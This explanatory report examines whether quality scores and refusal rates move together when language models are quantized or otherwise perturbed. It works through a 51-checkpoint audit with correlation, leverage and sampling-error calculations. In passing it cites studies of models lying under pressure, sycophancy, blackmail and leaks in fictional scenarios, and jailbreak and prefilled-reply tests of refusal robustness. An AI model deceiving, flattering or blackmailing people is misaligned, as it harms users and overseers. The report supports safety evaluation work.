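# Measuring Whether Quality and Safety Change Together When a Language Model Is Perturbed

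## What it means for quality and safety to change together

Before a language model reaches its users, someone has usually compressed it to fit on a smaller machine, trained it further on their own data, or removed parts to make it faster. These changes can make the model's answers better or worse, and they can also change how often it refuses harmful requests. Researchers measure the two effects with separate tests, and one result can improve while the other gets much worse. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compressed a Llama model with about one billion parameters using a method called GPTQ. The compressed model scored 8.5 points higher than the original on BERTScore, a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points.

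Anyone who looked only at the BERTScore would have concluded that the compression did no damage. When one intervention changes both the quality score and the safety score, can we infer anything about one from the other?

### Terms and signs

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a model or to how someone runs it. The most common one is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Most of those numbers are weights, the values a model learns in training. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) covers models with 4-bit weights and either 16-bit or 4-bit activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it works. The names readers will see most often are GGUF, a file format available in several precisions, and AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that usually go down to 4 bits.

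*Pruning* permanently removes weights or connections. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new, usually narrower data. *Weight noise* shifts each weight by a random amount. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have lost language after a brain injury. It argues for noise over pruning because an experimenter can increase noise smoothly and because pruning also alters the model's architecture.

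The *dose* is the strength of a perturbation, such as the number of bits removed, the share of weights pruned or the size of the noise. A *checkpoint* is one model in one perturbed state, and each checkpoint gets one quality score and one safety score. Changes are measured from the *baseline*, which is the unperturbed version of the same model or, if that isn't available, the least perturbed one. A *degradation curve* plots one metric against dose for one model.

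A *quality metric* scores how good or capable a model's outputs are. One example is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each next word or word fragment, so a perplexity of 6 means roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely continuations. *BERTScore* compares an answer with a reference answer by matching numerical representations of their words, so a good paraphrase can also score well. A *safety metric* scores safe behaviour. The usual one is the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Often a *judge*, a second language model that labels the answers, determines which ones count as declining.

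*Coupling* is the degree to which quality and safety change together under the same perturbation. In this report, higher scores mean better quality or greater safety, so the sign of perplexity is reversed because lower perplexity is better. The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive r means that quality and safety tend to rise or fall together, and a negative r means that one tends to rise as the other falls.

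### Three questions that get confused

Testing whether better models tend to be safer requires one quality score and one safety score from each model in a population of different models.

The question is whether quality and safety change together when one model is perturbed, so the relevant data come from that model's own checkpoints, not from other models.

A correlation between quality and safety scores cannot show that the loss of quality causes the loss of safety, because the strength of the perturbation affects both. Heavier compression could damage a model's grammar and its refusals separately, and the two scores would still fall together. A *dissociation*, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, is more informative (in a *double* dissociation, a second kind of damage does the reverse). For example, the Llama checkpoint stopped refusing with no loss of quality that BERTScore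 could detect, so a loss of that kind cannot explain the change.

Most of the published evidence concerns the comparison across different models, and people often read it as if it answered the other two questions.

### Do better models tend to be safer?

The best-known attempt to measure how quality and safety change together is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and several universities. They worried that many safety benchmarks actually measure general ability. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a developer can present a bigger model as a safer one.

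To get a single number for each model's ability, they first arranged the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical exam questions, in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find PC1, the direction along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC1)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its twelve rescaled results. PC1 accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, so a single "general ability" score was a fair summary of the data.

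Ren and colleagues next oriented each safety metric so that higher meant safer and computed its Spearman correlation (a Pearson correlation on ranks instead of raw values) with the capabilities score. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
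|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | causes little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
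| WMDP, cybersecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked ability closely. The WMDP result nearly follows from the scoring, since a model does well by getting hazardous questions wrong. The sycophancy result is more interesting because it doesn't follow from the scoring. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with ability while scores on tests of behaviour need not, though they warn against trusting that distinction without measuring. The jailbreak row is the closest to refusal, and the more capable chat models of 2024 did slightly worse on it.

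The choice of metric can greatly change the measured correlation, even when the concept being measured stays the same. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across chat models, calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.955 when measured by the Brier score, but at only 0.20 when measured by root-mean-square calibration error. The gap arises because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the Brier score is the average of (p − c)², which is calibration error, plus the average of p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. An accurate model therefore gets a good Brier score even if its confidence matches its results no better than a less accurate model's does.

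Later work has mostly found a wider split. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated lying from being wrong by first establishing which answer a model gives consistently when nothing is at stake, then pressuring it to state the opposite. Across 27 models, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability than with each other. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal was an exception, as it correlated strongly with over-refusal. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones, so a higher refusal rate can reflect general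 caution.

The answer also depends on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests into an ability score and compared it with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 over 21 models and −0.16 over 40. Among models from a single developer, the sign varied and the average was −0.14. In the same project, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those eighteen gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. A correlation computed over one model's GGUF ladder would also rest on about seven points.

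Comparisons within a model family show the same pattern. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

A model can avoid harm because it is too weak to do anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, showed risky screens to eight phone-operating agents and classified each next action as safe, unsafe or useless. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time but took the safe one only 19.0% of the time. On the published figures for all eight agents, general ability correlates weakly with the share of safe choices among relevant actions (r = 0.24) and strongly and negatively with the rate of useless actions (r = −0.91). A perturbation that makes a model less capable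 could therefore make it look safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) guards against this by giving an agent a permitted tool and a forbidden tool that would each complete the task. The forbidden tool is very easy to call, so an agent that avoids it is unlikely to be doing so only because it is incapable of using it.

### Why a correlation across models need not hold within one

Even if a quality metric and a safety metric correlated well across models, it would be a mistake to apply that result to a single model under compression. To see why, suppose three models each have a baseline and two quantized checkpoints, with a quality score and a refusal rate out of 100.

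| Model | Baseline (quality, refusal) | Light dose | Heavy dose | r within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40, 50 | 38, 53 | 36, 56 | −1 |
| Medium | 60, 70 | 58, 73 | 56, 70 | 0 |
| Large | 80, 90 | 78, 93 | 76, 96 | −1 |

Across the three baselines, the correlation between quality and refusals is +1, so the better models refuse more. The *pooled correlation*, computed over all nine checkpoints regardless of model, is 0.97. But no *within-model correlation*, computed over the checkpoints of one model, is above zero. In the small and large models, refusals increase as quality falls.

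The arithmetic behind this is short. The numerator of r is a sum of products, each checkpoint's distance from the average quality times its distance from the average refusal rate. That sum splits exactly into a part from differences between the models' averages, here 2,400, and a part from movements inside the models, here −24. The models lie far apart and quantization moves each of them only a little, so the pooled figure is almost entirely a fact about which models somebody happened to include. (If the within-model correlation is positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other, that is a *sign split*. The example has none.)

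A trend across groups can vanish or reverse within them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares a model's confidence with how far its answers depend on its written reasoning, in many languages. The correlation is −0.97 between languages but averages −0.01 within a language. The paper explains that a cause operating on whole languages should not produce a correlation among individual questions in the same language. The same could easily hold for models. If the companies that train the largest models also spend the most on safety training, quality and refusals will rise together across the market. But quantizing one finished model doesn't change what was spent on either, so its quality and refusals need not change together.

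### Who needs the answer

Teams that compress open models and ship them have the most at stake. Many run a quality check first and test safety only if quality drops, which Kadadekar describes as a tempting shortcut. These teams usually have a quality dashboard already, but skipping the safety tests saves only a limited amount of compute. In Kadadekar's audit, the quality runs took about 40 GPU-hours and the safety runs took about 35, plus 15 for the main judge.

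Perplexity is a very common choice for the first check. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines compression of the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already processed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity goes from 6.43 at 16 bits to 6.46 at 6 bits and 7.18 at 4 bits, then jumps to 30.96 at 3 bits. For most of the eleven models, alignment had collapsed at settings where perplexity was still near its baseline. Qwen-2.5-7B was an exception, because its perplexity went from 6.52 to 1,803 at 6 bits and any quality check would have rejected that setting.

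*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) offers a reason why a quantized model can become less safe without losing quality. Methods that quantize a trained model are designed to keep its numerical outputs close to the original's, but that objective does not specifically protect refusals.

A team that skips the safety test and relies on quality is using quality as a *proxy*, a metric used in place of one that nobody measures. A proxy needs much more than a positive correlation. Kadadekar requires that the relation be stable across model families and quantization methods, and that a rule for approving checkpoints by their quality not approve any whose safety has deteriorated. Even with a high correlation, there can be a few such checkpoints, and the team may be about to ship one. A checkpoint whose quality holds or improves while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage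 points is a *hidden-danger checkpoint*. Kadadekar found nine among 51, including the GPTQ version of the small Llama model.

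## Building matched measurements of quality and safety

Correlating quality with safety requires a pair of scores for every checkpoint, and many of the errors that can ruin the correlation arise while collecting those scores. The experimenter has to choose a series of increasing doses, fix one baseline for each model, and then run both sets of tests on every checkpoint under the same settings, with enough repeats to show how much the scores vary by chance. Kadadekar's audit of quantized models is a good worked example because it does most of this, and its gaps are instructive.

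### The 51 checkpoints

The audit covers six open models from four families: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Its dose ladder has seven GGUF levels: FP16 (the 16-bit original), Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight. Four models have all seven levels, while Mistral and the larger Qwen lack FP16, which makes 40 checkpoints. Five AWQ and six GPTQ checkpoints, all at about 4 bits, bring the total to 51. (The AWQ conversion failed on Phi-2.)

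Every checkpoint answered 735 quality prompts, including summarization, question answering, code and creative writing, and 468 safety prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) documents the safety half of this data. The safety prompts are 100 openly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions about common misconceptions and 198 questions that test for social bias. Each refusal rate is calculated only from the 220 answers to the harmful requests and jailbreaks.

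Testing seven levels is useful because a model's response can reverse between them, and testing only one could give the wrong idea of the curve. A program that looks for refusal phrases put Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate 10 points below its baseline at Q4_K_M and 18.6 points above it at Q3_K_S, though a judge model detected no change at either level.

The values for individual checkpoints come from a companion document, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which mixes in figures from earlier versions. It reports 51 checkpoints, but the list meant to cover them all has 47 rows and omits the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two 7B models. It gives the average refusal change under AWQ as −36.4 points in a table and −27.8 in the comments below it. It is safest to take headline counts from Kadadekar's paper and use the technical report only for the changes at single checkpoints. The BERTScore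 and refusal changes that appear in both documents match.

### Changes from baseline

Each change is the checkpoint's score minus the baseline's score on the same metric. The unquantized Llama-3.2-1B refused 206 of the 220 prompts and its GPTQ version refused 56, so the change in refusal rate is (56 − 206)/220, or −68.2 percentage points. The BERTScore change comes from the same subtraction on the quality prompts, and the two changes together make one data point.

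Subtracting each model's baseline score removes differences between the models' starting levels, which alone can produce a high pooled correlation. It doesn't change the correlation among one model's checkpoints, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. But if a baseline scores 3 points too high by chance, every other checkpoint of that model looks 3 points worse. The baseline should therefore be measured with more prompts or repeats than any other checkpoint, but this audit used the same number for all of them.

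Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B use Q8_0 as their baseline because Ollama, the program that ran the GGUF files, offered no FP16 version of them. The changes measured for these two models therefore leave out any damage from going from 16 to 8 bits. That damage is probably small, since going from FP16 to Q8_0 changed the refusal rate by +0.9, −1.8, 0.0 and −0.9 points in the four models that have both levels.

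### Why bits per weight is not a common dose

It is tempting to put all of a model's checkpoints on one axis by their bits per weight. Here is what happens with Llama-3.2-1B, using the changes that Banterhearts lists:

| Checkpoint | Bits per weight (approx.) | BERTScore change | Refusals out of 220 | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 0 | 206 | 0 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | −0.2 | 208 | +0.9 |
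| Q6_K | 6.5 | −0.5 | 207 | +0.5 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | −0.7 | 202 | −1.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | +1.9 | 199 | −3.2 |
| AWQ | 4 | +8.3 | 70 | −61.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | +8.5 | 56 | −68.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | +1.0 | 176 | −13.6 |
| Q2_K | 2.5 | −9.6 | 81 | −56.8 |

The GGUF levels form a sensible curve on their own, with little change down to Q4_K_M and a collapse at Q2_K. AWQ and GPTQ don't fit that curve. GPTQ lost 68 points at about 4 bits, whereas Q4_K_M lost 3 with less than one bit more, and Q3_K_S lost only 14 with fewer bits than GPTQ.

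Matching bits per weight exactly doesn't solve the problem either. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B used 5.00 bits per weight. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the copy made with MLX software continued into harmful content 4.1 points more often than the original, while the Q4_K_M copy showed no clear change.

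The size of the change to the weights does not work well as a common dose either, because changes of the same size can have different effects. Kaya took the rounding error E, the difference between the quantized weights and the original weights W, and made fake errors of the same size by shuffling E or replacing it with random noise. The fake errors shifted the models in both directions, and these shifts averaged close to zero, while the real errors produced clear shifts. Damage to the model's predictions was no better as a common dose. The format that damaged predictions most in all three models did not change Qwen2.5-3B's tendency to continue a harmful reply.

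Scaling one particular quantization error did behave like a dose. Kaya built models with weights W + aE, where E is the error that quantization adds, so a = 0 gives the original model, a = 1 the quantized model and a = 2 twice the damage. For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreak prompts fell almost linearly, by 7.2 points per unit of a. At a = ½, the model's predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. This degradation curve applies only to that one quantized copy.

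In an audit like Kadadekar's, a degradation curve should therefore connect only the GGUF levels. AWQ and GPTQ each add one separate point, and a correlation that includes them no longer describes change along a single series of quantization levels.

Pruning has the simplest dose, the share of weights removed, but the damage also depends on which weights are removed. For fine-tuning, the dose can be the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, since each epoch starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the whole run needs repeating. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) did this with five random seeds. In one control, which trained models on text they had generated themselves, safety improved after the first epoch but ended slightly below its starting point after enough training.

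Compressing the KV cache is convenient because it leaves the weights unchanged, so one loaded model can run at every compression level. However, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that the bit-width at which alignment began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families. Weight noise allows many random draws at each noise level.

### How much of a change is noise?

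With 220 prompts, a refusal rate can change only in steps of 1/220, or 0.45 percentage points. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 90% refusal rate this is √(0.9 × 0.1/220), or about 2.0 points, and at 50% it is 3.4 points. A change is the difference between two such rates. If their errors were independent, the standard error of a change near 90% would be about 2.9 points, and chance alone would often produce changes of up to 5 or 6 points.

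The mild doses in the audit look much like this. Sixteen of the non-baseline GGUF checkpoints have more than 5 bits per weight. Their refusal rates rose in nine, fell in five and stayed the same in two. No change exceeded 5 points, and all sixteen fall within the 95% range expected from chance. These doses may still have an effect, but their order along the curve carries almost no information, and a rank correlation would give it as much weight as the collapse at Q2_K.

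Banterhearts puts the smallest change the design could reliably detect at 18.3 points, which seems too pessimistic. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level is 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the refusal rate and n is the number of prompts. It gives 18.3 points for about 117 prompts at a 50% refusal rate. With all 220 prompts, it gives 13 points at a 50% refusal rate and 8 at 90%. By that standard, sampling error is unlikely to explain the large AWQ and GPTQ losses, but Mistral's losses of 12 and 16 points are closer to the detection limit.

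Since every checkpoint answers the same prompts, a paired comparison, which uses only the prompts whose label changed, can detect smaller changes. If 22 of the 220 labels differ between two checkpoints and there is no real effect, the standard error of the change is √22/220, or 2.1 points, instead of 2.9 for an unpaired comparison. To detect a drop of 3 points from 90%, an unpaired comparison needs roughly 1,600 prompts per checkpoint, while a paired one needs about 870 if a tenth of the labels change. Pairing requires keeping the label of every answer, not only the averages.

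Labels do change that often for no interesting reason. Kaya used 8-bit copies as a control because their predictions of ordinary text were almost identical to the originals'. When the replies began with a supplied compliant opening, the judge labeled the copy's reply differently from the original's on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but the overall rate changed by at most 1.2 points. Comparing a 4-bit checkpoint with an 8-bit one in this way is an easy check that the instruments aren't producing the effect.

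### Decoding and repeats

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. The *temperature* controls how random decoding is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or word fragment). Kadadekar's audit used temperature 0 throughout, with the same seed and a limit of 256 new tokens per answer. The prompt template also has to stay fixed. Llama's template contains a date, which Kaya kept the same so that runs on different days would be comparable.

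At temperature 0, a second run may add no information. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same weights with two of the models, and all of them matched the originals. But this isn't guaranteed on every system. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusal decisions flipped at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Measuring how a model behaves with random sampling, which is how most users encounter it, requires several samples per prompt.

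For AWQ and GPTQ, it is more important to repeat the quantization itself. Both methods use a set of example texts, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. Different examples produce different rounding errors, and Kaya's results suggest that refusals depend on the particular error. In Llama-3.2-3B, six artificial errors of the same size changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Kadadekar's audit has only one AWQ and one GPTQ copy per model, made with default settings, so we can't tell how much of a loss comes from the method and how much from that copy. A copy can also be broken. Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text so badly that it had to be left out.

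### Different software and different prompts

The most serious weakness of the 51-checkpoint design is that the GGUF checkpoints, including all the baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints ran in the Transformers library. Every difference between an AWQ or GPTQ checkpoint and its baseline therefore combines the effect of quantization with the effect of switching software.

The second effect, that of the software, is usually small, but researchers can't assume that it is. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured it on 2,400 decisions by two models that pick an answer from a fixed list. Switching software with 16-bit weights changed 0.25% to 0.67% of the decisions, while 4-bit quantization within one program changed 3.5% to 5.8%. Kaya found no significant difference between two programs running the same unquantized chat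 models. But Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that the software alone could shift benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

The quality scores in this audit give some reason to suspect that more than quantization changed between the baseline and the quantized checkpoints. Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 BERTScore points under both AWQ and GPTQ. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, it gained 25.8 and 27.3 points. Two methods that round weights differently would be unlikely to improve a model by nearly the same large amount. A simpler explanation is that both checkpoints differ from the baseline in some other way, such as the software or the way it formats prompts. If so, quantization may have lowered the quality scores while this other difference raised them, and some checkpoints that look like hidden dangers could be joint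 failures of quality and safety.

Results for Llama-3.2-3B also conflict. In Kadadekar's audit, its AWQ and GPTQ versions refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. Kaya compared AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same model with an original that ran in the same software, and found no clear change under AWQ and 5.2 points *less* compliance with jailbreaks under GPTQ. The prompts, judges and quantization settings also differed, so the conflict doesn't prove that software caused the drop in Kadadekar's audit. An unquantized run in Transformers would do much to settle the question. Kadadekar had already loaded unquantized models alongside the AWQ and GPTQ ones to examine their internal activity, so this run would have taken little extra work. Software alone seems unlikely to account for a 68-point loss, but it could account for much of Mistral's 12-point loss.

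The quality and safety tests also used different prompts, which is fine for comparing averages but rules out studying item-level overlap, meaning whether the answers that lost quality are the ones that stopped being refusals. Banterhearts explains the quality gains by saying that the model wrote longer and more coherent harmful content where it used to give short refusals. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because the quality scores came from summaries, code and other harmless tasks. One remedy is to score both properties on the same replies. Kaya's judge could label a reply to a harmful request as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, which at least separates a model that has stopped refusing from one that has stopped making sense.

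### Testing two perturbations at once

Deployed models often have more than one change applied to them, such as when a company quantizes a model and also runs it at a high temperature. Testing each change alone can't show whether one worsens the effect of the other. A factorial design tests every combination. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time at baseline, 15% after quantization and 14% at a high temperature. If the effects simply add, the combination should give 19%. The *interaction* is the observed rate minus that prediction, so an observed 24% would mean an interaction of +5 points and an observed 17% would mean −2.

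*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) used such a design on nine models from six families. It tested three precisions (FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 161 configurations. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 responses. The interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined damage was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Temperature had its clearest effect on consistency. In vulnerable models, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly.

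Quantization itself did less harm than in Kadadekar's audit. Attack success stayed level or fell in the 4-bit versions of seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at baseline, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. By contrast, all five of Kadadekar's AWQ checkpoints refused less than their baselines. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, and Kadadekar's figures may include a software effect, so the size of the typical AWQ loss is still unclear.

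Few audits test combinations of perturbations. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same research program as Kadadekar's data, adds up the safety losses from quantization and from serving many requests at once, but acknowledges that nobody has checked whether the two effects are independent. A factorial study of coupling would need a quality score as well as a safety score for each combination. An experimenter could then see whether a high temperature changes the relation between quality and safety or only makes both scores noisier.

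## Correlating two degradation curves, with a worked example

Once every checkpoint has a quality change and a refusal change, the Pearson correlation, r, is the usual summary of how closely the two follow each other. It pairs the values of the two degradation curves at each checkpoint and ignores the dose. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a good first example because its correlation between BERTScore and refusals is the highest of the six models in Kadadekar's audit, although that correlation depends on three checkpoints.

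### Computing r

Let x be a checkpoint's BERTScore change and y its refusal change, both in percentage points, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over the n checkpoints. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The differences x − x̄ and y − ȳ are called deviations. A checkpoint adds a positive product to the numerator if it is above average on both metrics or below average on both, and a negative product if it is above on one and below on the other. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of each metric's units and spread, which keeps r between −1 and 1.

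Banterhearts lists eight checkpoints of this model besides the baseline. The refusal changes come from the program that looks for refusal phrases, and a judge model gives different figures. The average BERTScore change is −5.91 points and the average refusal change is −15.29.

| Checkpoint | x (BERTScore) | y (refusals) | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | +0.15 | −0.91 | 6.06 | 14.38 | 87.1 |
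| Q6_K | −1.41 | +1.36 | 4.50 | 16.65 | 74.9 |
| Q5_K_M | −0.78 | +3.18 | 5.13 | 18.47 | 94.8 |
| Q4_K_M | −2.62 | −4.09 | 3.29 | 11.20 | 36.8 |
| Q3_K_S | −1.75 | +0.45 | 4.16 | 15.74 | 65.5 |
| AWQ | −13.67 | −24.55 | −7.76 | −9.26 | 71.9 |
| GPTQ | −12.98 | −47.73 | −7.07 | −32.44 | 229.3 |
| Q2_K | −14.23 | −50.00 | −8.32 | −34.71 | 288.8 |

The products add up to 949.1. The squared deviations add up to 290.8 for BERTScore and 3,541.2 for refusals, so r = 949.1/√(290.8 × 3,541.2), which is 0.935. Including the baseline as a ninth checkpoint, with a change of zero on both metrics, only moves r to 0.937.

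The same sums give the slope of the best-fitting line, 949.1/290.8 = 3.26, so each extra point of BERTScore lost goes with about 3.3 more points of refusals lost.

### How much can eight checkpoints show?

A correlation from eight checkpoints could be quite far from the value that many more would give. The standard way to put an interval around r is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the sampling error roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.70 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for z is 1.70 ± 0.88, or 0.82 to 2.58. Converting back gives an interval for r of 0.68 to 0.99.

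The usual test of whether r differs from zero uses the statistic t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, t is about 6.5. It is often easier to look up the critical value of r. According to a table from the University of Sussex, r must be beyond ±0.88 with five checkpoints, ±0.75 with seven and ±0.71 with eight to be significant at the 5% level. Banterhearts computed the correlations for the two 7B models from five checkpoints each, so even an r of 0.85 would not have differed significantly from zero.

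According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the interval also assumes independent pairs from a bivariate normal distribution, meaning a single cloud of points that thins out evenly from its centre. These data don't meet those assumptions. The eight checkpoints aren't independent random draws, because they all derive from one set of weights, they answered the same prompts, and the experimenter chose which doses to test. Their scores also form two separate clumps instead of a single cloud.

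### Three checkpoints produce the correlation

Five of the eight checkpoints have BERTScore changes between −2.6 and +0.2 points. The other three, AWQ, GPTQ and Q2_K, have changes between −14.2 and −13.0 points.

Without the three collapsed checkpoints, r falls to 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 0.96. The refusal changes of the remaining five range from −4.1 to +3.2 points, which sampling error alone could produce. There may be a real relation among mild doses, but five checkpoints are too few to show it. *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis* (Cuperlovic-Culf, Surendra and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the sample size needed to detect a given correlation. By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.47 at the 5% level requires about 33 checkpoints.

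Adding back only Q2_K raises r from 0.47 to 0.99. Statisticians call this kind of influence *leverage*. A point's leverage on a fitted line is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)², which depends only on how far its x lies from the average and cannot exceed 1. Q2_K has a leverage of 0.975 among the six GGUF checkpoints, so the line has to pass almost exactly through it.

We can split the numerator of r as in the earlier three-model example, this time grouping the checkpoints into mild and collapsed. The difference between the two group averages contributes 943.4 of the total 949.1, and variation within the groups contributes the other 5.7. Within the collapsed group alone, r is 0.02. Those three checkpoints lost nearly the same amount of BERTScore, but AWQ's refusal rate fell 25 points and Q2_K's fell 50.

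The correlation of 0.935 comes mostly from the same three checkpoints breaking on both metrics. A quality check would have caught all three. The data don't show a gradual relation between quality and safety, though Banterhearts concludes that the two "genuinely co-vary" in this model. The fitted line predicts that a checkpoint losing 6 points of BERTScore would lose about 16 points of refusals, but the nearest checkpoints are more than 3 points away on one side and almost 7 on the other.

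Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, illustrate the problem with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different but all have a correlation of 0.81. In one of them, every point but one has the same x value. The remaining point produces the whole correlation, which is still statistically significant (p = 0.002). They also warn that a correlation is worthless when the data form separate clusters. That seems slightly too strong for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where r at least reflects that the two collapses coincide.

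Automatically removing Q2_K as an outlier would leave a correlation among changes too small to distinguish from noise. Q2_K is the only GGUF checkpoint of this model that clearly broke, and the audit is meant to detect breakage. Pernet and colleagues recommend correlations that give outliers less weight or remove them. Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012) reply to similar advice in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, arguing that statistics alone can't determine what counts as an outlier because that depends on what the researchers are studying. They are right about a case like this one. It is better to report r both with and without the collapsed checkpoints so readers can see the difference.

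### A correlation that hides a collapse

Llama-3.2-1B has the opposite problem. Over the eight quantized checkpoints listed in the previous section, the average changes are +1.09 for BERTScore and −25.51 for refusals. The products of the deviations sum to −340.3, and the squared deviations sum to 228.5 and 6,692.1 respectively, so r = −0.275, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.53. Reliably detecting a correlation of this size would take about 100 checkpoints.

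That figure alone makes quality and refusals look unrelated, even though the refusal rate fell by 57 to 68 points at the three checkpoints where BERTScore changed most. BERTScore rose by more than 8 points under AWQ and GPTQ and fell by 9.6 at Q2_K. The products for AWQ and GPTQ add up to −577, while the product for Q2_K is +335, so they largely cancel.

If we correlate the refusal change with the absolute value of the quality change, r becomes −0.973. In this model, larger changes in BERTScore in either direction went with larger losses of refusals.

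This after-the-fact correlation deserves much less trust than its size suggests. The pattern in these eight points was the reason for taking absolute values, so the same points can't also test it. Three collapsed checkpoints again account for most of the correlation, which is only −0.37 among the other five. The pattern also doesn't hold for the next model in the family, Llama-3.2-3B, where the same calculation gives +0.46. A better test would compare each quantized model's answers directly with the original model's. That would measure how much the output had changed, without relying on a quality score that can go up or down for other reasons.

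The correlation for Llama-3.2-1B also depends heavily on which checkpoints go into it, as does the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Checkpoints included | r for Qwen2.5-1.5B | r for Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.94 | −0.28 |
| The six GGUF checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| The five GGUF checkpoints without Q2_K | 0.47 | −0.51 |

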